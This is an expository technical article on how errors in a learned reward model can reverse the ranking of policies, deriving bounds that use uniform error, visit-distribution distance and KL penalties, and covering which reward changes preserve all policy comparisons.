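# How errors in a learned reward model change which policies look better

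## What it means to compare policies with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In a board game, the rules define the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or an attractive picture, so developers collect people's judgements of many examples and train a second program, a reward model, to predict them. They then use its scores in place of the reward they had in mind. The scores are never exactly right, but developers mostly need to know which of two programs is better. Slightly wrong scores can still rank the two correctly, so the errors often do no harm, but sometimes they make the worse program score higher.

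### States, actions and returns

Lambert (2025) introduces the setting with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it, while a much worse one chooses between on and off with equal probability. After each action, the room warms or cools to its next state, following physics that no policy can change.

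To compare two policies we need one number for each, and that number is the return, the expected discounted sum of rewards. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: the reward at step t enters the sum multiplied by γ^t. Writing s for states, a for actions and r for the reward, the return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A perfect thermostat, which earns 1 at every step for ever, has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and in general such a sum comes to 1/(1 − γ). "Better", for policies, just means a higher return.

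There is a second way to write the return, and most of the theory of reward error depends on it. Count how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, give a visit at step t the weight γ^t, and multiply the totals by 1 − γ. The result is the visit distribution, d^π, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as "the discounted share of visits". The factor 1 − γ is there to make the shares sum to one. At any single step the probabilities of all states and actions sum to one, so the weighted visits over all steps sum to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ) again. Now, a policy collects r(s, a) each time it visits s and takes a. Its return is therefore each reward times the weighted number of visits, added up:

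J(π) = (average of r under d^π) / (1 − γ)

If a thermostat with γ = 0.9 spends 80 per cent of its discounted time in the comfortable range, its return is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Discounting gives early steps more weight, so this share differs slightly from the ordinary share of time. In the survey's example of a machine that wears out and needs replacing, the machine under the best policy is good 66.7 per cent of the time in the long run but 69.0 per cent of the discounted time, because the process starts with a good machine.

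So far, r has been the true reward, which expresses what the designers or labellers want. Replacing r with the learned reward r̂ in the same formula gives the learned return, Ĵ(π). The visit distribution d^π doesn't change, because it depends on what the policy does and not on the reward. If e = r̂ − r is the error at each state and action, the learned return minus the true return is the average of e under d^π, divided by 1 − γ. When γ is close to 1, this division greatly magnifies the average error. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step changes the return by 1 point, though on a scale where a perfect thermostat would score 100.

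### One prompt, one response

Most recent work on reward models concerns language models, where the setting is simpler. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends. As Lambert explains, the response does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, and its return is the expected reward of one response. Implementers usually set γ = 1 here, which is harmless because there is only one reward to add up. In the formula above, however, the one-step case corresponds to γ = 0, because every term after the first disappears and the division by 1 − γ has no effect. An image generator fits the same description, with a picture as the response. Long conversations fit it less well, and Lambert notes that one can model them as problems with several steps.

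The true reward in this setting can be almost any property that a response can have more or less of. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, mention the correctness of a mathematical proof and the helpfulness of a chat response. A property is the true reward if the designer wants to maximise it but does not have access to it.

### Training a reward model and putting it to use

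A reward model is trained on preference labels, each of which records which of two or more outputs somebody judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date, and the user preferred the second answer. Developers gather many thousands of these labels. They then take a language model already trained on large amounts of text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward, and adjust its parameters so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher reward. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the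 probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards.

Predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so the labels carry no information about the absolute level of the reward. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The error r̂ − r is therefore meaningful only after we fix a common zero for the two rewards. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) fixes it by requiring the rewards of all actions in a state to sum to zero. The choice of zero doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because a constant added to both returns cancels when we subtract one from the other.

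A developer can use a reward model to rank existing policies. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, trained a reward model on 1.17 million comparisons of images and used it to choose between image generators. Each generator produces several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the generator with the highest mean score is chosen. That mean estimates Ĵ for that generator on that prompt. One generator, Kolors, averages 10.55 over all categories of prompt, 11.79 on characters and 9.87 on design. These scores have no natural unit, so they are useful only in comparison with other generators' scores.

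Ma and colleagues then use the reward model in a second way, to pick the best of several new images from the winning generator. The simplest version of this for text, called best-of-N sampling, draws N responses to a prompt from a base policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. This doesn't change the language model's parameters, but it does produce a new policy because it changes the probability of each response, and Huang and colleagues analyse it as one.

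The third use is training. An algorithm samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. It repeats this thousands of times. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy it started from. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

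How much a fault in the reward model matters depends on how the model is used. The fault affects a ranking of a few finished image generators only if at least one of them produces the kind of image that the model overrates. Training, however, searches an enormous space of policies for whatever scores high, including the kinds of response that the model overrates.

### Kinds of error

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) counts a reward model as erroneous if it differs from the true reward on even one input-output pair. Every learned reward probably has errors by that standard, so it helps to distinguish errors by cause and size.

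One cause is that the reward model cannot express the true reward at all. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of a fixed list of features of the response. Two responses with identical features then get identical scores, however different their worth, and a million further labels will not separate them. This is approximation error. The other cause is that the labels are too few or too noisy to find the best reward function among those the model can express, which is estimation error. Luo and colleagues separate the two in a short inequality. Let l(f) be the expected log-likelihood of a label under a reward function f, roughly how well f predicts the labellers' choices in general, and let l̂(f) be the same quantity on the N labels in hand. Then

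l(r) − l(r̂) ≤ 2 · max |l(f) − l̂(f)| + min [l(r) − l(f)]

with the maximum and the minimum over all functions f that the network can represent (strictly, a supremum and an infimum). On the left is the amount by which the learned reward predicts labels worse than the true reward would. The first term on the right is the estimation error, which Luo and colleagues call stochastic error. In their bound it falls roughly with the square root of the number of labels and rises with the size of the network. The second is the approximation error. It does not depend on the number of labels, and a larger network makes it smaller. A developer who enlarges the network is trading one for the other, at least in this bound.

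The two common measures of the size of a reward model's error can give very different values. The uniform error, ε, is the largest absolute difference between learned and true reward over all states and actions. The average error is the expected difference over a stated distribution of data. Huang and colleagues use the expected squared difference over responses from the base policy. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the base policy, and the reward model is exactly right on 999 of them and 0.5 too high on the last. The average absolute error is 0.0005, while the uniform error is 0.5. If a policy learns to give only that last response, the reward model overestimates its expected reward by 0.5.

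Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people labelled while optimisation concentrates on the region where it is badly wrong. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) similarly object to test sets because a good result guarantees accuracy only for data distributed like the test set, and optimising the learned reward changes the distribution. A bound on the uniform error would remove this worry, but nobody can derive one from a sample of labels, because the worst error may be on a response no labeller has seen.

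### Two responses in the wrong order

Two policies are compared by the sign of their policy gap, which is the return of one minus the return of the other. The gap is J(π) − J(π′) under the true reward and Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π′) under the learned one. The learned reward ranks the policies correctly when both gaps have the same sign. If the signs are opposite, choosing the policy with the higher learned return means choosing the worse policy. The resulting loss is called regret, the true return lost by choosing one policy instead of a better one.

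Suppose that, for one prompt, response A has a true reward of 0.60 and response B has 0.50, and the reward model is off by at most 0.06 on each. It may then score A at 0.54 and B at 0.56. The true gap is 0.10 in favour of A, but the learned gap is 0.02 in favour of B, so choosing B gives a regret of 0.10. Each error is smaller than the true gap, but because they are in opposite directions, together they shift the gap by 0.12, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

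If the model had instead overrated both responses by 0.06, the scores would be 0.66 and 0.56, and the gap between them would not change. If the errors could not exceed 0.04, A would still score higher in the worst case, by 0.56 to 0.54. The ranking can reverse only if an error exceeds 0.05, half the true gap, and a similar bound holds for policies that act over many steps. Luo and colleagues point out that an imperfect reward model can still lead to the right policy when the best action is well ahead of the alternatives.

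The damage also depends on what the developer does with the scores. Suppose the base policy gives A half the time and B half the time. Its true and learned returns are both 0.55 because the errors of −0.06 on A and +0.06 on B cancel, so a developer who checked only the mean score on the base policy's responses would find nothing wrong. Best-of-N sampling returns A only when all N draws are A, so the true return drops to 0.525 with two draws and to about 0.506 with four. Training without a penalty leads the policy to give B every time. The learned return then rises from 0.55 to 0.56 while the true return falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and a developer who watches only the learned return will report an improvement.

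The size of the error needed to reverse the order of two policies is easy to calculate for one prompt and two responses. Over many steps, the errors add up. If the error is measured as an average rather than a uniform bound, the result also depends heavily on which distribution the average is taken over.

An error of 0.06 is plausible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller comparing A and B would choose A only about 52.5 per cent of the time. It would take about 1,600 independent comparisons of that one pair to reduce the standard error of the observed share to 1.25 percentage points, half of A's lead over an even split. Real datasets spread their labels over a vast number of pairs and rely on the reward model to generalise from one to another.

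A developer can ignore some errors because they cancel, like the 0.06 added to both responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that certain errors even help, because a reward model that scores mediocre responses too low can steer training away from them, making the true reward rise faster than it would with correct scores.

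## Proofs from a bound on the largest reward error

A reward model can reverse the order of two responses to a prompt only if at least one of its errors is at least half the difference between their true rewards. A short proof extends a version of this rule to policies that act over many steps. It assumes that |r̂ − r| ≤ ε for every state and action, and that replacing the true reward r with the learned reward r̂ does not change the starting states or the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

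### From a single step to a policy gap

Take one run of a policy π and score it with both rewards. At step t the two scores differ by at most ε, and discounting shrinks the difference to at most γ^t ε. Adding up the steps and averaging over runs gives

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Now bring in a second policy, μ. The error in the policy gap is the error in one return minus the error in the other:

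[Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] − [J(π) − J(μ)] = [Ĵ(π) − J(π)] − [Ĵ(μ) − J(μ)]

Each bracket on the right lies between −ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ), so the learned gap is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the true one.

It follows that if π beats μ by more than 2ε/(1 − γ) under the learned reward, π is also better under the true reward. A developer who knows ε can check this condition, because everything else in it comes from the learned reward. Likewise, if the true gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ), the learned reward ranks the two policies correctly. If the true gap is smaller, the learned reward could rank them in either order.

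Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. True returns then lie between 0 and 100, each learned return is off by at most 1, and the difference between two policies' learned returns is off by at most 2. If one policy's learned return is 3 higher than another's, its true return must also be higher, but a lead of 1.5 doesn't guarantee this. In practice the developer estimates learned returns from a limited number of runs, so the lead has to be large enough to cover the sampling error as well.

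Training raises a slightly different question, since it looks for the best policy and doesn't just compare two given ones. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest learned return and π* the one with the highest true return. We can split the regret of π̂ into three brackets:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Each outer bracket is at most ε/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same three brackets for a policy optimised in an inaccurate simulator. Real training rarely finds the exact maximum. If it stops δ short of the best learned return, the regret bound grows by δ. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Dual-Frontier*, a study of when an agent can rely on a learned model of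 its surroundings.

This bound is the same whether we choose among three finished policies or search through billions, because the reward error is at most ε everywhere. A bound on the average error doesn't give the same guarantee, because a search can still find places where the error is large.

For tasks that last exactly H steps without discounting, the sum has H terms of size ε, so each return is off by at most Hε and each gap by at most 2Hε. H takes the place of 1/(1 − γ) above, which is why researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. For a language model that gives one response, H is 1 and the gap is off by at most 2ε.

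Zhu and colleagues show that no proof can remove the factor 2, using a one-step example with two actions. The first action has true reward 2ε and learned reward ε, and the second has true reward 0 and learned reward ε. Both errors have size ε, but the learned rewards tie, so an optimiser that breaks the tie towards the second action loses 2ε. If we lower the first action's true and learned rewards by a small amount δ, the optimiser strictly prefers the second action and loses 2ε − δ. If the optimiser faces the original tie at every step forever and always picks the second action, it loses 2ε/(1 − γ).

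Identical dynamics matters more than it may seem. The general result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, describes as a foundational result in reinforcement learning. It bounds the error in a policy's estimated value when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are known only to a given precision. Transition errors are much the more expensive of the two. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the rewards exact and let the transition probabilities be off by k in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss is

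2γk / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k))]

With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, this comes to 99.5 out of a possible 100, compared with 2 for a reward error of 0.01. A wrong transition can put the policy in the wrong state for every later step, whereas a wrong reward distorts the score of only one step. The assumption that only the reward is wrong holds for single responses from a language model, because they involve no transitions. It also holds for a robot that learns in the real world, as long as only its reward comes from a model.

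### Counting only where the policies differ

The general bound allows for errors of +ε all along the path of π and −ε all along the path of μ. That cannot happen where the two policies do the same thing in the same state, because r̂ makes the same error for both. Visit distributions let us use this. The error in one return is the average of e under that policy's visit distribution, divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting one such expression from the other gives

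error in the gap = Σ [d^π(s, a) − d^μ(s, a)] · e(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is an equality with no slack in it: the gap error is the inner product of d^π − d^μ with e, divided by 1 − γ. Visits that the policies share drop out, however large the error there.

To turn the equality into a bound, note that both visit distributions sum to one, so their differences sum to zero. We can therefore subtract any constant from e without changing the total. The best choice is the midpoint between the largest and the smallest error, which leaves nothing larger than half the spread, (max e − min e)/2. The absolute differences between the two distributions add up to twice their total variation distance, TV(d^π, d^μ). Multiplying the two,

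|error in the gap| ≤ (max e − min e) · TV(d^π, d^μ) / (1 − γ) ≤ 2ε · TV(d^π, d^μ) / (1 − γ)

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) derives a more general bound for world models, which are learned simulators. A world model's errors depend partly on which policy is running in it, so the bound has an extra term for each policy. These terms vanish when the model and the real environment have identical dynamics. The paper does not claim the underlying identity as new, since it is one textbook formula subtracted from another, but the identity explains how a model's return estimates can all be wrong and still put the policies in the right order.

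If r̂ exceeds r by a constant 0.3 everywhere, ε is 0.3 and the general bound at γ = 0.99 is 60, which is useless, even though the errors have zero spread and every learned gap between policies is exactly right. (Rescaling the reward by a positive constant, or shaping it in certain ways, also preserves the order of all policies.) Half the spread is therefore a better measure of error than ε for comparing policies, and it is never larger than ε.

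The TV factor makes the bound much tighter when two policies behave alike. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and TV = 0.05, it lowers the bound from 2 to 0.1. A lead of 0.15 under the learned reward is then enough to prove that the leading policy is also better under the true reward, which it was not with a bound of 2.

A TV of 0.05 is a demanding condition, however, because TV depends on which states the policies visit as well as which actions they choose. Suppose two policies choose differently with probability at most δ in every state. One early difference can lead them to different states from then on, so the probability that they have diverged by step t, counting from zero, can be as high as (t + 1)δ, the quantity that Zhu and colleagues use in a similar argument. Averaging over steps with discounted weights allows a TV of up to δ/(1 − γ). To guarantee 0.05 at γ = 0.99, δ must be at most 0.0005,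 or one decision in 2,000. In many tasks a different choice has only a brief effect, as when a thermostat makes one odd choice and the room soon returns to its usual temperature, but the guarantee cannot assume this.

Similar policies also have similar true returns. With rewards between 0 and 1, their true gap is at most TV/(1 − γ), which is 5 in the example. A gap error of 0.1 is 2 per cent of that maximum, the same proportion as 2 out of 100. Similar policies are therefore easier to rank only in the sense that a gap of a given size is more trustworthy between them than between dissimilar ones.

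We can make this precise by ignoring the visits that the two policies share. We define one mean learned reward over the visits that π makes in excess of μ, and another over those that μ makes in excess of π. The learned gap is the difference between these means multiplied by TV/(1 − γ). The bound contains the same factor, so it cancels, and the order is certain whenever the means differ by more than 2ε, regardless of the horizon. Comparing two long-running policies therefore reduces to comparing two responses to one prompt, with each policy's excess visits in place of a response. In the example, a lead of 0.15 means that π averages 0.03 more learned reward than μ on the 5 per cent of visits where they differ, which is more than 2ε = 0.02.

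Ariq and Ahmad predict from their version of the bound that ranking should be easiest among nearby checkpoints of one training run, and harder between different algorithms or after long optimisation against the model. Their experiment supported the prediction about nearby checkpoints on only one of two simulated tasks. The prediction about optimisation matters most for learned rewards. As training moves a policy away from where it started, TV approaches 1 and the sharper bound reduces to the general one.

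### Training with a KL penalty

The penalty for moving away from the base policy is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. For a single prompt with base policy π₀, training with penalty weight β maximises the learned version of

J_β(π) = (average of r under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

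The penalty does not involve the reward, so it is the same under r and r̂. The three-bracket argument therefore still applies, and the policy trained on r̂ loses at most 2ε of the penalised true objective. With a penalty, we can often prove a much tighter bound.

The first step is a formula for the best policy. Define

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy takes the base policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Taking logarithms, log π*(a) = log π₀(a) + r(a)/β − log Z. Put this into the definition of KL(π‖π*) for an arbitrary policy π, multiply by β, and the terms rearrange to

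β · KL(π‖π*) = β log Z − J_β(π)

The left side is never negative and is zero only at π = π*. So π* really is the best policy, its objective is β log Z, and any other policy falls short by exactly

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π‖π*)

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves this identity for language models. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for multi-step tasks, where the loss is the discounted sum of such divergences along the policy's own path.

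Training on r̂ leads to π̂, which has the same form with r̂ in place of r. Because r̂ = r + e, π̂ is proportional to π*(a) · exp(e(a)/β). The error in the reward has become a factor on the probabilities, and a larger β weakens it. A little algebra, which Liu carries out for errors of a different origin, turns the divergence into

KL(π̂‖π*) = log (average of exp(X) under π̂), with X = (ē − e)/β

where ē is the average of e under π̂. The quantity X has mean zero, and its values lie in an interval no wider than 2ε/β. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, puts the right-hand side at no more than the squared width divided by 8, which is ε²/(2β²). Multiplying by β gives

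J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β)

The loss now depends on the square of the error because the penalty makes the objective smooth around its maximum, where a small change in the policy lowers it very little. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, and a tiny error can move all of that probability to another response.

An example shows how close the bound is to the actual loss. Suppose responses A and B have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model is 0.1 too low on A and 0.1 too high on B, and the base policy chooses them equally often. The learned rewards are both 0.5, so training does not change the base policy. The optimal policy under the true rewards would choose A more often, and the loss from not doing so is β log cosh(ε/β), where ε = 0.1.

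| β | Quadratic bound, ε²/(2β) | Linear bound, 2ε | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0099 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.093 |

At β = 0.5 the quadratic bound is twenty times smaller than the linear one and almost exact. At β = 0.05 it is half the linear bound, and once β falls below ε/4, here 0.025, the linear bound is tighter. Liu finds the same change in how much data learning needs. The loss becomes quadratic in the error once the error falls below β. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors on both sides of the change, for a learner that tries one action at a time and sees a noisy reward.

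The figure of 0.01 is the loss in the penalised objective, which penalises any move away from the base policy, and not the loss in true reward. In the example at β = 0.5, the best penalised policy earns a true reward of 0.520 and π̂ earns 0.500. The loss is only half of that 0.020 difference because π̂ incurs no penalty. In general, π* does not maximise the true reward alone, so a small error can raise or lower the true reward roughly in proportion to ε.

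A heavy penalty also limits the loss from a bad reward model. Suppose a reward model gives every response a score of 0.5. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its uniform error can be as large as 0.5, and the bound becomes 1/(8β). Training on this model just returns the base policy, so at β = 5 the base policy is guaranteed to be within 0.025 of the penalised optimum. This guarantee requires no labels, so it doesn't show that the reward model has learned anything. A developer who wants the highest true reward needs a small β. Liu notes that with a uniform base policy, the penalised optimum can fall short of the unpenalised one by up to β times the logarithm of the number of actions, for each step of the effective horizon. For one prompt with 1,000 possible responses and β = 0.05, that allows a shortfall of 0.35.

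Long tasks weaken the quadratic bound too. A reward error of ε can shift the estimated long-run value of an action by ε/(1 − γ). Squaring this and adding up the losses over the effective horizon gives ε²/[2β(1 − γ)³]. At γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.5, this is 100, while the linear bound is 2. Adding up the worst case at each step can overstate the loss. Liu shows that it does so by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) when the errors come from estimated transitions, because it ignores how the errors at successive states are related. Still, the quadratic bound is mostly useful for single responses.

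### Errors in a value function

An older and better-known result looks very similar and is easy to confuse with the bound on reward error. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, study a program that knows the rewards but only approximates the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would collect from each state onwards. The program acts greedily. In each state it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. If the estimates are off by at most ε_V in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

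2γε_V / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state with the greatest loss, L. The greedy action there looks at least as good as the best action under the estimated values, so its true value is at most 2γε_V lower. The loss from the next state onward is at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. So L ≤ 2γε_V + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε_V/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee credit the original result to Bertsekas and tighten it by a factor of γ.

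The formula resembles 2ε/(1 − γ), but its error term, ε_V, is in units of return. In the running example, returns range from 0 to 100, so an error of 1 per cent of that range is ε_V = 1. The bound is then 198, almost twice the largest possible loss, whereas a 1 per cent error in the reward gives a bound of 2.

Singh and Yee also cover the case where the rewards are wrong by up to α, which adds 2α/(1 − γ) to their bound. Solving the task exactly for r̂ produces a value function that is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). Substituting that for ε_V and ε for α gives 2ε/(1 − γ)², or 200 on the example. The direct argument gives a bound a hundred times smaller because it uses a fact that Singh and Yee's theorem does not assume. A policy that is optimal for r̂ is optimal for one fixed reward throughout, so its mistakes at different steps all come from the same function e. An arbitrary approximate value function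 need not match any single reward, and its errors can cause the greedy policy to make a new mistake at every step.

### Finding a value for ε

All of these proofs assume a value for ε, and for a learned reward there is usually no way to justify a small one. Singh and Yee acknowledge the same problem with their own bound, since nobody can compute the error without knowing the optimal value function. They offer a substitute, an upper limit that a program can calculate from its successive approximations, but that calculation uses the true rewards, which the designer of a reward model doesn't have.

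Estimating every reward separately takes far too many scores. Suppose each of 1,000 responses is scored repeatedly, with noise of standard deviation 1. Ji and colleagues use a standard confidence interval that holds for all responses at once. Reducing its half-width to 0.01 at 90 per cent confidence takes about 600,000 scores per response, or 600 million in all, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses to a prompt. Reward models need fewer scores because they generalise, but this leaves their errors on unlabelled responses without a bound. The same difficulty arises in theorems about learning with a KL penalty. Ji and colleagues point out that one earlier result achieves a fast rate only under a strict condition on how evenly the data cover the responses, and the constant in that condition can be arbitrarily large.

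*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of the KL bound that doesn't require a limit on the largest reward error. If r̂ is nowhere below r, it bounds the penalised loss by the mean squared error over the learned policy's own responses, divided by β.

The uniform bound therefore describes a typical reward model poorly. Its most obvious use is for errors that somebody introduced on purpose. If an engineer rounds a reward model's scores to one decimal place to save memory, every score moves by at most 0.05. Among policies that give single responses, the rounding can then reverse the order of two policies only if their mean scores were within 0.1 of each other. Here r is the original score, so ε is known exactly.

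*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) uses a bound on the largest reward error to study learning from one set of data when many different rewards may matter later. If two rewards differ by at most η everywhere, the optimal values they give differ by at most η/(1 − γ). Infinitely many rewards can't be checked one at a time, but with this bound it is enough to check a finite set of closely spaced rewards, because the bound covers all those in between.

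The proofs also need the error bound ε to hold only on states and actions that at least one of the two policies visits. In best-of-16 sampling, for example, the chosen response is worse than the best of the sixteen by at most twice the largest reward error among them, regardless of the errors on other responses. People can judge all sixteen responses to estimate that largest error.

Zhu and colleagues use the comparison to decide when to accept a proposed change of behaviour. Its predicted advantage must exceed a bound on the model's error plus the sampling error. They measure the model's error on a set of comparisons whose true outcome is known and set the bound high enough to cover a chosen share of them, rather than using a worst-case ε. In tests on three benchmarks of tool use, an agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 63.5 per cent of tasks by itself, 50.8 per cent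 when it always followed a learned world model, and 91.6 per cent under the rule. A bound calibrated in this way holds on average over comparisons like the ones measured. It isn't guaranteed to hold for a comparison picked because its predicted advantage was unusually large, which is how training picks policies.

The inequality can also be used to infer a minimum reward error from an observed reversal. Suppose fresh measurements at γ = 0.99 show that the policy with the higher learned return is truly worse by 1 point. The learned gap was then wrong by at least 1, so the reward model must be off by at least 0.005 somewhere. If the two policies differ by a TV of only 0.05, the error must reach at least 0.1. Even a small reversal between two nearly identical policies is therefore evidence of a large reward error, and the states and actions to check are the few that one policy visits more than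 the other.

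## Proofs about when two rewards rank all policies alike

Two rewards can differ by a large amount and still rank all policies the same way. If the true reward r lies between 0 and 1 and a reward model outputs 100r, the two can differ by as much as 99, but every learned return is 100 times the true return, so the ranking doesn't change. Two rewards can also be numerically close and rank policies in opposite orders. If the true reward is 0.01r and the learned reward is −0.01r, they never differ by more than 0.02, but whenever one policy is strictly better than another under the true reward, it is strictly worse under the learned one. Skalse and colleagues use examples like these to argue against judging a reward model by its numerical distance from the true reward.

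The −0.01r example is consistent with the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound on the error in the difference between two policies' returns. With ε = 0.02, the bound allows an error of 0.04/(1 − γ), but true returns differ by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), so the bound does not rule out a reversed ranking. An error of 0.02 is small only if the true reward varies by much more than 0.02.

### Changes that leave every comparison intact

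Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states. The result holds for a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, where the reward r(s, a, s′) can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state s and action a.

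Positive scaling is multiplication by a positive constant, as with 100r.

Potential shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. An engineer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose a robot should leave the bedroom for the hall, and the engineer gives the bedroom a potential of 2 and the hall a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, going to the hall earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and coming back costs 10 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.2. The round trip adds 7 − 0.9 × 8.2 = −0.38 in total. Staying in the bedroom for two steps adds −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2, which is also −0.38, so the robot gains nothing by walking back and forth. The same cancellation happens on any path. Each potential after the first enters the discounted sum once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the starting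 state's remains:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀)

All policies start from the same distribution of states, so shaping shifts all their returns by the same amount. If the engineer gave the robot 7 points for entering the hall and took none away for leaving it, the robot could collect them again and again. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs to hand-made bonuses that do not come from a potential. Adding a constant to every reward is shaping with the same potential in every state.

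Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a corridor is open three times in four, and the true reward for choosing it is 3 either way. A reward model that gives 4 when the corridor is open and 0 when it is blocked has the same average, 0.75 × 4 = 3, so each policy has the same expected return under both rewards. The model can also assign any reward to a transition that never occurs, such as the robot jumping from the bedroom to the garden, without changing these returns.

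No other change to the reward preserves the order of all policies. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights given by the visit distribution. The visit distributions of all policies fill a solid region, and policies that tie under the true reward form flat slices through it. A learned reward that ranks policies the same way must have the same slices in the same order, so Ĵ must equal a positive multiple of J plus a constant. Only shaping and redistribution change a reward without changing its returns by more than a constant. They still allow many different rewards. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 numbers, but the region of visit distributions has only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. The other 4,000 dimensions of the reward have no effect on any comparison.

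The condition is simpler for a language model that gives one response per prompt. There are no next states to redistribute reward over, so shaping only adds a number to all the rewards for a given prompt. The learned reward therefore ranks all policies correctly only if it equals c · r plus a number that can depend on the prompt, with the same positive c for every prompt. If c differs between prompts, the ranking can change. Suppose two prompts are equally frequent, and policy A is 0.3 better than policy B on the first and 0.4 worse on the second. B is better by 0.05 on average. A reward model that is exact on the first prompt but halves all differences on the second puts A ahead by 0.05.

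Redistribution is harmless only in an environment where the model's average rewards match the true ones. If the corridor becomes blocked half the time, the model's average falls to 2 while the true average stays at 3. Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the environment, only positive scaling and shaping are guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

Changes to a reward that preserve every comparison between policies can still affect training. With a KL penalty of weight β, training on 100r gives the same policy as training on r with a weight of β/100, so the scale of the reward affects how far the policy moves from the base policy. Shaping can speed up or slow down learning, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) finds that its usefulness depends on the program's initial value estimates.

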